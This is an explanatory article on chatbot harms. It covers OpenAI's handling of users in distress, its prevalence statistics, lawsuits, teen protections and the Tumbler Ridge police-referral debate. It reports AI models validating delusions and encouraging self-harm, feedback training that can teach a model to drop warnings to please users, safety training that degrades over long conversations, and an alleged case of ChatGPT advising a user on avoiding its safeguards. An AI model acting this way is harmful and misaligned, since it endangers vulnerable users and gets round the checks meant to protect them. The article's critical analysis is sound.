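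Evidence of worse harm from deployed systems is still circumstantial. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take harmful actions came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They think this training could explain the behaviour, but they could not test the idea because they had no access to those models' training.

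### Learning from corrections instead of approval

Users also tell a chatbot what it got wrong, which is often more useful than a heart reaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 27% refined or corrected an earlier request, while about 1% expressed satisfaction.

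The researchers, from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used the corrections to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If a user asked for statistics missing from the first answer, for example, the model rewrote the answer to include them, and training favoured the rewrite over the original. Before training, a reward model discarded rewrites that scored below the original, so that Llama would not learn from bad requests. For messages without a correction, another version used a summary of the user's past preferences to choose between several answers.

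Both versions followed instructions and suited individual users better than the comparison methods did, and a study with human judges supported this. The version that used past preferences won 77.9% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of general answers. Jin and colleagues found that filtering for quality was essential. One weakness is that they had replaced ChatGPT's answers in WildChat with Llama's, so the users' corrections referred to answers that the model in training had not written. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks also rose, from 26.5 to 31.8, but in that experiment, simulated users pointed out the errors.

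Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from a correction without writing a new answer. The model looks again at its original answer, this time with the user's next message in view. For each token, the method calculates:

A = ln(probability with the user's next message / probability without it)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the explanation's first word from 0.6 to 0.2, A is about −1.1, and training makes that word less likely. If the user instead changes the subject, the probabilities stay about the same and the model learns almost nothing. The method is therefore less sensitive to irrelevant messages than one that treats every continued conversation as a success.

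The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained signs of feedback. They repeated the training with 14,000 random ones:

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
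| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest but fairly consistent. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved more on general answers, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Training it to imitate the answers in the same conversations lowered its score on general answers to 18.9, so the benefit must have come from real users' replies rather than from the answers they received.

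These results are good evidence that real conversations can make a model more useful. They provide much less evidence about safety, because none of the benchmarks in the table tests for manipulation or for different treatment of vulnerable users. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method does not by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model. In the therapy simulation, a gambler might respond to a sound warning by telling the model to stop lecturing. The method could then make such warnings less likely, just as it removes an unwanted explanation from a yes-or-no answer. The researchers suggest giving the model principles for interpreting feedback when it looks back at its answer, so that it could learn from a complaint about format without learning to drop a warning.

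## ChatGPT and users in mental distress

In the therapy experiments by Williams and colleagues, a language model played the troubled user, but real people in distress also confide in chatbots. OpenAI had not built ChatGPT for this purpose, but by August 2025 the company saw people using it for life advice, coaching and emotional support. Some of them were in acute crisis.

OpenAI had at first treated the danger mainly as a problem of forbidden content. According to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, respond with sympathy and direct people to a crisis line. Classifiers blocked answers that went against this training, with stronger protection for minors and people who had not signed in.

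These measures work best when a single request or answer is clearly dangerous. But a person who is losing touch with reality may not ask for anything forbidden. OpenAI gave the example of someone who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might assume the person is playing and reinforce the belief by asking curious questions about it.

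That August OpenAI also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. *The New York Times* later found nearly 50 people who had had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, according to the extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Cases found by reporters can't show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without a chatbot.

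### The Raine case and long conversations

Matt and Maria Raine, a Californian couple, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denied responsibility. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". OpenAI could foresee that suicidal users would talk to ChatGPT, since it had been training its models to respond to such users for more than two years. It is for the court to decide whether the company should have foreseen this particular failure.

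In the same month, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. A company that tests only single prompts would miss the later answer. OpenAI's classifiers also sometimes underestimated the severity of content and let it through, and the company said it was adjusting their thresholds.

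The company also explained why it did not report users at risk of suicide to the police. It considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private, and contacted the police only about threats to other people.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, set out a plan for the next 120 days. Parental controls followed that month. According to Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), a parent who links their account to a teenager's can block access at set times and gets a notification in a few high-risk situations, but can't read the conversations. The controls apply only if the accounts are linked.

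OpenAI also began routing sensitive messages to other models. If a user raised an emotional subject with GPT-4o, the system could switch to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system made this choice for each message, that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Routing depends on recognising a sensitive message, but a user may gradually become delusional without sending one, just as none of the parcel scammer's forty notices looked suspicious by itself.

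Age prediction was meant to extend protection to teenagers who had not told OpenAI their age. OpenAI (2025) planned to use its own data to estimate whether each user was under 18 and to move those it identified as minors to a more protected version of ChatGPT. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that when the estimate was uncertain, OpenAI would assume the user was a minor, and that adults could then prove their age.

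This default misclassifies more adults in order to misclassify fewer children. Suppose one user in 10 is a minor, and the system recognises 90% of minors but mistakes 10% of adults for minors. Among 1,000 users, it would put 90 minors and 90 adults in the protected version and leave 10 minors in the adult one. The real error rates may be quite different. After the rollout began in January 2026, misclassified adults complained, and OpenAI let them correct the error through Persona, an outside identity-checking firm, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely*.

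OpenAI also revised the Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the goals that the revision made more explicit. The model should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming baseless beliefs that may be linked to distress, respond safely and with empathy to possible delusion or mania, and notice indirect signs of suicide risk. In one sample conversation, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The revised model acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down, and encourages the user to contact a doctor or someone they trust.

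The company pursued these goals in five steps: it defined the kinds of harm, measured them, had outside clinicians review the definitions, changed the model or product, and measured again. It wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, which it called taxonomies, and used them to train the model and track the results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the resulting model update to 3 October. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing future models.

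Two later changes addressed gaps from the August 2025 account. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that adults could name a friend, relative or caregiver whom the company might notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detected a serious risk. This offers an alternative to calling the police, but only for people who enrolled before the crisis. The same month, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to another. OpenAI reported that, with the summaries, GPT-5.5 Instant gave 39% more safe responses about suicide and self-harm and 52% more about harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

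OpenAI had also considered building a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT. Its February 2026 account of its mental health work does not mention this idea.

### The October 2025 figures

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress, together with results for the new model:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
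|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages containing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers as graded by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable answers in an automated test, August GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
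| The same test, new GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The first two rows measure how often users show warning signs. They are not diagnoses or counts of people ChatGPT harmed. The weekly figure for suicide covers users with explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one column, so adding the weekly shares would count them twice.

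Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, compared the 0.07% with the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman had recently claimed. That comes to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% would be 1.2 million. The yearly total could be much larger, depending on how many of the same people appear each week.

The estimates are also sensitive to small classification errors because the events are so rare. Suppose that 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier catches 80% of them, or 560. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, it adds about 500 false positives, and an uncorrected count gives a prevalence of 0.11%. A false positive rate of 0.1% would raise that estimate by almost half, to 0.16%. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives to find enough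 of the real cases, and warned that its estimates might change materially.

Clinicians interviewed by *The New York Times* thought OpenAI might be understating the risk. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, they pointed to studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That figure describes people who might be vulnerable at some time, while OpenAI's 0.07% counts people who showed signs in one week, so the two aren't directly comparable. The higher figure is still a reason to doubt that only people already in crisis need a careful answer.

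### How OpenAI graded the answers

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the work. Some wrote ideal answers, some advised on the approach and some rated the safety of answers. For the comparison with GPT-4o, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from difficult conversations. The clinicians bring expertise that OpenAI's own staff may lack, but OpenAI chose them, and members of the same group helped define what counts as a good answer.

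Clinicians who rated the same answer agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether it was acceptable. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. A common way to correct for this is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of answers. If each approves half of the answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and κ is 0.48. If each approves 80%, chance agreement is 68%, and κ is only about 0.19. In its post, OpenAI gives the raw percentages and describes the reliability as "fair", so readers can't tell which κ is closer to the actual value. This disagreement doesn't cancel out the improvement over GPT-4o, but it means that in roughly a quarter of cases, two experts differ on what the model should have done.

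The automated test used more than 1,000 conversations for each subject. OpenAI chose them because they were likely to produce bad answers, so a score of 92% does not mean that ChatGPT answers 8% of distressed users badly. The score is more useful for comparing versions of the model.

Even then, the size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. For psychosis and mania, undesired answers fell by 89% on the automated test, from 73% to 8%, but by 65% in real use. The clinicians' figure suggests a smaller gain. In August, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If GPT-4o gave 100 poor answers, the August version would give fewer than 75 and the October version, at the clinicians' 39% reduction, would give 61, an improvement of less than a fifth. This is only a rough check because the measurements used different conversations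 and graders, and all of them may be accurate. But they all show a reduction, so some real improvement is likely.

### Better answers and less harm

A higher score on a test set means the model gives more acceptable answers to the test conversations. A lower rate of undesired answers in production is stronger evidence because it concerns real users, but neither result measures whether fewer people came to harm.

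The production figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI published only the relative reduction, not the rates before and after the update. It also judged the answers by the same taxonomies it had used to train the model. If those taxonomies omit something that matters to a person in crisis, the training won't teach it and the measurement won't show that it is missing.

As with the simulated therapy users, an overall rate can improve while a small group does worse. Here, that group might be people who have very long conversations.

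OpenAI tested such conversations separately and reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new and difficult set. It did not specify whether this figure applied to each answer or to a whole conversation. If each answer has an independent 95% chance of being safe, a conversation with 20 answers has only about a 36% chance of being safe throughout.

Whether better answers prevent harm depends on what people do after reading them, and OpenAI can't see most of that. One person may call the crisis line that ChatGPT suggests. Another may find the suggestion cold, stop mentioning suicide and change the subject. The second person would make the company's figures look better, because fewer messages would contain signs of distress.

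OpenAI could learn more about whether the new model helped people by running an A/B test and asking volunteers in both groups weeks later how they were and whether they had sought help. Such a study would need many people because severe outcomes are rare, and those in the worst state would be the least likely to reply. OpenAI's October post reports no such study. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the new model answered distressed users better, by the standards of OpenAI and the clinicians it consulted, but doesn't show how many people this helped.

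### Adler's request for figures over time

Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, responded to the figures in an essay for *The New York Times*, reprinted in DT Next's *Moral hazard*. He called their publication a small step but objected that nobody could tell whether the problems had become less common, because OpenAI had left out earlier rates. He wanted regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish recurring reports on other safety problems. The newsletter Platformer was more welcoming but also hoped for updated data within six months or a year.

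OpenAI is not known to have replied directly to Adler in public. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published four months later, describes new tests that simulate long conversations and reports more than 900 million weekly users, but it gives no new prevalence figures. If the share of users with signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, growth from 800 million to 900 million users would have raised their number from 1.2 million to 1.35 million.

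OpenAI had warned in October that its methods would keep changing and that later measurements might not be comparable. The August version of GPT-5 scored 50% on the October test of emotional reliance, but what appears to be the same version scored 69% in a system card a month later. The company could solve much of this problem by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample of conversations and publishing both results. Social media companies face the same problem whenever they change their definitions.

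If Adler's time series showed a rise in the share of distressed users, ChatGPT might be harming people's mental health, or more people in distress might have come to trust it. OpenAI would need to publish two series, one for how often users show signs of distress and one for how often ChatGPT answers those users badly. The second would be a better test of the company's safeguards.

### Adult content

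While it was adding these protections, OpenAI also planned to loosen its rules to allow erotic content for adults who had verified their age. Altman announced the plan on 14 October 2025, saying the company had "mitigated" the mental health problems associated with ChatGPT. OpenAI had updated the model 11 days earlier but did not publish the results until 13 days after the announcement, so the public could not check his claim against them when he made it.

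The rule had come from experience with real use. In the essay reprinted by DT Next, Adler recalls that in 2021 his team found sexual stories in a customer's role-playing game, apparently AI Dungeon. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as "explicitly lewd". After months of debate, OpenAI banned all erotic uses. Adler says the main concern was users' intense emotional attachment to chatbots, and that the company had no tools for managing it safely.

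Altman defended the change as one example of giving adults more freedom. "We are not the elected moral police of the world," he said, as Fortune reported. This is a reasonable objection to a ban based on taste, but it does not answer Adler's concern about attachment. OpenAI reported in October that undesired answers about emotional reliance had fallen by about 80%. But the company measured this while ChatGPT restricted erotic conversations, so the result could not be used to predict how the model would behave once they were allowed.

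OpenAI missed its December 2025 target for allowing erotic chats in ChatGPT, then missed another in early 2026. On 26 March, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely after employees, advisers and investors objected. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI said it first wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. That research would have been just as relevant before OpenAI announced the feature. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

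### A separate version for teenagers

OpenAI had once specified a single ideal behaviour for all users. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, the default for users it identifies as 13 to 17. According to Elgan, this version has tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content, and it is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. OpenAI also extended its notifications to parents to cover eating disorders. Elgan took the launch as proof that the company could make ChatGPT safer for adults and chose not to. Adults may have good reasons to discuss violence or sex, so some of the limits would be hard to justify for them, but the reason for a rule against feigning affection depends less clearly on the user's age.

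Tangermann (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, judged from first impressions that the product was unlikely to improve matters much. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens more thoroughly, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Such a test can show that failures still occur, which OpenAI does not dispute, but only OpenAI has the data to show how often teenagers encounter them. Both findings are compatible with the outside studies that found GPT-5 and its successors less likely than GPT-4o to endorse delusions, because a model can improve a great deal and still fail under determined testing.

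In October 2025 Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by 25 November. The ban removes harmless conversations along with dangerous ones, and it depends on detecting age as heavily as OpenAI's rules do. But outsiders can check it more easily, since they only have to find out whether a minor's account can start an open-ended conversation.

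Character.AI was also the defendant in one of the first important lawsuits of this kind, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user. A federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed, but did not decide whether a chatbot is legally a "product". The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq.

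### The courts as an outside check

The suits against OpenAI have not produced a ruling on the central question either. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) puts the number at 12. Of eight cases that the plaintiffs' motion discussed, five concerned deaths and two involved minors. In the latest reported step, the judge in charge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

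Two other rulings came on 13 April 2026. A federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The decision was about procedure, because OpenAI had argued that a separate state case ruled the suit out, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A California judge also ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing in May, which made a legal duty of a step that is usually the company's choice. The man's former girlfriend had claimed that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

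Some newer lawsuits concern the safeguards that OpenAI introduced after the Raine case. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents of Mathias, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that no one warned them. Parental notifications had existed for seven months by then. It is unclear whether the notification system failed or whether it did not cover Mathias because the family had not linked their accounts.

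Another family is suing OpenAI over the death of Bowen Wan, an epilepsy patient who died in February 2026 after GPT-4o allegedly helped her stop her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the Model Spec, OpenAI's behaviour rules for its models, makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, while its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The family argues that there should have been an equally firm rule on medication. OpenAI noted that it had since discontinued GPT-4o. But Wan was using it months after OpenAI reported better answers from GPT-5, so an improvement in the default model had not reached everyone.

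On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others. They are seeking penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to how ChatGPT deals with young people, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) points out that the suits share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they are not eight separate investigations. OpenAI replied that its protections for young people were ahead of many competitors' and that no system could be perfect, in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

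None of these allegations has been proved in court. But plaintiffs can demand internal records that outside testers cannot get, such as test results, classifier scores and employees' warnings. In the coordinated California cases, these demands will be handled together. OpenAI has cautioned that court processes can be slow and opaque and that these cases involve private information, so much of what the lawyers learn may never become public.

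## Tumbler Ridge: when to report a user to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI considered reporting a user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, to the police because of her conversations, but decided against it. That August, the company said that it contacted the police about threats to other people, but not about users at risk of suicide. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school.

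### What OpenAI confirmed and what others allege

OpenAI explained its handling of the case in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 26 February 2026. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the user's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then examined it to determine whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether the case warranted a referral. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

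OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who open new accounts missed Van Rootselaar's second account. The company found it only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. In April, Sam Altman published a letter regretting that nobody had alerted the authorities, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

What happened inside OpenAI before the ban is in dispute. British Columbia, which is suing the company, alleges that reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports the province's claim that OpenAI's leaders refused because the case did not meet a higher threshold. The plaintiffs say that two employees made the recommendation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas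 por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI says the case fell short of its threshold, but some of its staff may have disagreed.

Lawsuits filed in September also accuse OpenAI executives of putting the company's image ahead of safety. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes a statement from Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, calling it "completely untrue" that political or public relations factors were involved.

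The magazine *Mother Jones* reported later that month on what it said were Van Rootselaar's conversations. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* summarises the allegations that the conversations leading to the ban concerned an attack on a real place other than the school, and that ChatGPT later discussed violence with her on the second account and advised her on avoiding its safeguards. OpenAI did not respond to The Canadian Press's requests for comment on the *Mother Jones* article. If the report is accurate, ChatGPT's answers were a separate failure that a different rule on calling the police would not have corrected.

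About eight months passed between the ban and the killings, so the threat may have been credible but not imminent, and OpenAI's threshold required both. If the plaintiffs are right about the recommendation, the reviewers and their managers may have agreed that the user was dangerous and disagreed only about how soon she might act. Requiring imminence protects people who write something alarming in anger, but it also rules out reporting someone whose plans develop over months.

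The ban made Van Rootselaar harder to follow. She moved to another account that OpenAI did not connect with the first, so anyone reviewing her later conversations would not have had the earlier warning. If a company bans a user it considers dangerous and tells no one else, it relies heavily on recognising that user again.

### The revised referral rules

O'Leary's letter describes some changes that OpenAI had already made and others that it promised to make:

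| Subject | Already in place by 26 February 2026 | Promised in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for a referral | More flexible, since a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing | Further revision with the Canadian government and experts |
| Difficult cases | Mental health and behavioural experts help assess them | Continued analysis of how OpenAI judges imminent and credible risk |
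| Contact with the police | Referrals in some cases | Direct points of contact with Canadian police |
| Banned users who return | A detection system, which had missed the second account | Stronger detection, with priority for the highest-risk offenders |
| Automated detection of violence | Thresholds for flagging an account | Periodic assessment of those thresholds |
| Users in distress | Directions to sources of support | More local helplines and other services |

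The most important change is to the criteria, which still require an imminent and credible risk but now let reviewers infer it from signs other than a stated date. Someone planning violence has little reason to give a chatbot a date, so a rule that requires one will miss many real threats. OpenAI did not publish the signs reviewers use or examples of cases that do and don't meet the criteria.

In the letter, OpenAI also says that it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today. This is a clear admission that the old rule gave a different result from the new one, but it is a weak test of the new rule because OpenAI already knew what the user had gone on to do. A better test would mix this file with others from the same period and give them to reviewers who did not know the outcomes. OpenAI could then see whether the reviewers identified this case and how many harmless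 users they would also have reported.

OpenAI says it began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". That suggests the revision started before the shooting, though the letter doesn't make clear when the new criteria took effect. If they were in force by early February, applying them to accounts that OpenAI had already banned for violence might have identified this one before the shooting. When a company relaxes a threshold, the cases it previously rejected are an obvious place to look for mistakes, and there are far fewer of them than there are conversations on the service.

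Solomon's office said in September that OpenAI had since reviewed past cases, strengthened its threat assessment and set up direct contact with the cybercrime centre of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). According to Narcity, the office thought it "premature" to call these steps sufficient, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute was still reviewing OpenAI's practices. The minister had not known about the conversations *Mother Jones* described, although he had summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa seven months earlier.

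O'Leary's letter doesn't include the number of referrals under either set of criteria. Those numbers would show how much more often OpenAI now goes to the police, but readers would also need to know what the police found, because a tenfold rise could mean that OpenAI was catching many more dangerous people or reporting many more harmless ones.

### Why most flags would be false

The difficulty comes from how rare such plans are. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates of OpenAI's performance. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. An automated system detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers then read every flagged case and refer 90% of the people planning violence and 1% of the rest.

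| Stage | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | 1,199,998,800 |
| Flagged by the system | 1,188 | about 1,200,000 |
| Referred to the police after review | about 1,069 | about 12,000 |

The automated system misses only 12 of the 1,200 dangerous people, but about 1,010 of every 1,011 people it flags are harmless. Reporting every flag would send the police 1.2 million names, only 1,188 of them belonging to dangerous people. Even if the system made a tenth as many false flags, it would still flag about 100 harmless people for each dangerous one.

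Bayes' rule shows how much each stage contributes. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the person is planning violence / probability if not)

Before the flag, the odds that a given user is planning violence are 1 to 999,999. The flag multiplies them by 0.99/0.001, or 990, which brings them to about 1 to 1,010. A reviewer's decision to refer multiplies them by another 0.9/0.01, or 90, which brings them to about 1 to 11. Most referrals are therefore still mistaken, because the initial odds are so low that even two strong pieces of evidence don't overcome them.

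The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If one user in 100,000 were planning violence, nearly half of referrals would be correct. Nobody can measure the real rate from conversations alone, partly because "planning violence" can mean anything from a passing fantasy to a detailed intention. A company also can't count the plans that people never mention to the chatbot or later abandon.

### What human review can add

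A reviewer can see that a violent passage belongs to a novel, or that an angry message about a brother-in-law follows an hour of complaints about a wedding. The user's earlier conversations can help the reviewer tell a single outburst from a growing preoccupation. The more the reviewer's evidence differs from what triggered the flag, the more it improves the odds of a correct judgment. A reviewer who rereads only the flagged sentence may repeat the original mistake.

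Human reviewers can't catch cases that the automated system never flags, such as the 12 in the example. They also usually won't know facts that are missing from the conversation, such as whether the user owns a weapon, has threatened someone in person or is already known to the police. The police can check some of these things, which is an argument for telling them about uncertain cases instead of waiting for the conversation alone to settle the question.

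Review at this scale is also expensive. If the 1.2 million flags came in over a year and each took ten minutes to read, the work would take about 200,000 hours, or roughly 110 full-time employees. A company the size of OpenAI can afford that, but ten minutes is very little time to assess a stranger's state of mind. Giving each case an hour would require more than 660 people.

With more flexible criteria, reviewers catch more real threats but also make more mistakes. Suppose that, under a looser rule, they report 95% of the people planning violence instead of 90%, and 3% of everyone else instead of 1%. They would report about 60 more dangerous people and 24,000 more harmless ones, or about 400 extra mistakes for each additional real case.

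Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the police do with a report. If an officer checks a few records and makes a phone call, 400 mistakes may be acceptable for a chance to prevent a mass killing. If armed officers arrive at the door, mistaken reports could get people hurt. OpenAI can choose its threshold, but the police decide how to respond, and their response will differ between countries and even towns.

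OpenAI also gets very uneven evidence about its errors. A killing it failed to prevent becomes international news, and journalists and lawyers examine every step of the decision. A user frightened by police questioning over a short story may never tell the company. If the police stop a threat, it may look afterwards as if it was never serious. If OpenAI revised its rules only in response to public failures, it would keep lowering the threshold for reporting users without seeing most of the harm this causes.

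### The dispute over a duty to report

In a suit filed in April, the families claim that OpenAI was negligent because it did not report the attacker after her account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Telling the police would not have required any new surveillance, because OpenAI's system had already scanned the conversations and its employees had judged the conduct serious enough for a ban. It would have intruded further on her privacy but would not have changed how the company monitored anyone else.

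British Columbia makes a related point about OpenAI's appeal to privacy. Tom's Hardware reports that the company had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy already allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. OpenAI was free to report the user to the police, though no rule required it to.

David Eby, British Columbia's premier, asked for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. Sean Fraser, the federal justice minister, threatened new legislation if OpenAI did not change its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Common rules would take the decision to report away from a company that has commercial reasons to keep its users' trust, and would require companies to handle a threat the same way whichever chatbot received it.

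Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks a duty to report would be a mistake (*More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, 2026). He distinguishes regulating a chatbot's answers from regulating what users tell it. Governments can require safer answers without making companies watch their users more closely, he argues, but a duty to report suspicious statements would encourage that monitoring. If the standard for reporting were low, people could face police investigations over private conversations. He also expects such a rule to spread, because emails, text messages and documents in online storage pass through technology companies too, so the same reasoning would cover almost everything people write.

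JCCF (2026), a report by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms in Calgary, also warns that the proposals would bring private conversations with AI under state surveillance and threaten rights to privacy and free expression. Advocates quoted by The Logic (2026) feared that efforts to prevent another tragedy could expose intimate exchanges. Reporting can also make people less safe, because a person with violent thoughts who wants help may stop mentioning them if the chatbot might call the police, and would then miss any advice to see a doctor.

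Geist concedes that, in hindsight, reporting this user would have been better than only banning her. He wants the public to judge OpenAI by its procedures and whether it followed them. The base-rate example supports him to some extent, since even a well-chosen threshold will miss some killers, and one terrible outcome cannot prove that the threshold was wrong. But following a bad procedure is a poor defence, and outsiders could not assess OpenAI's procedure because the company had not fully disclosed it. Geist therefore proposes that companies publish their standards for escalating cases and annual totals of their disclosures to governments and the police. If the standards turned out to be too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

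The two sides disagree most about cases that a company has not yet found. A duty that applies only to what employees discover gives a company a reason to look less carefully, because it can't be blamed for failing to report something it never saw. Legislators could counter this by also requiring companies to search conversations for threats, but that is the general surveillance that Geist and the civil liberties groups oppose. A narrow duty to report cases that reviewers have already confirmed would avoid most of the new monitoring, but it would also weaken the incentive to review.

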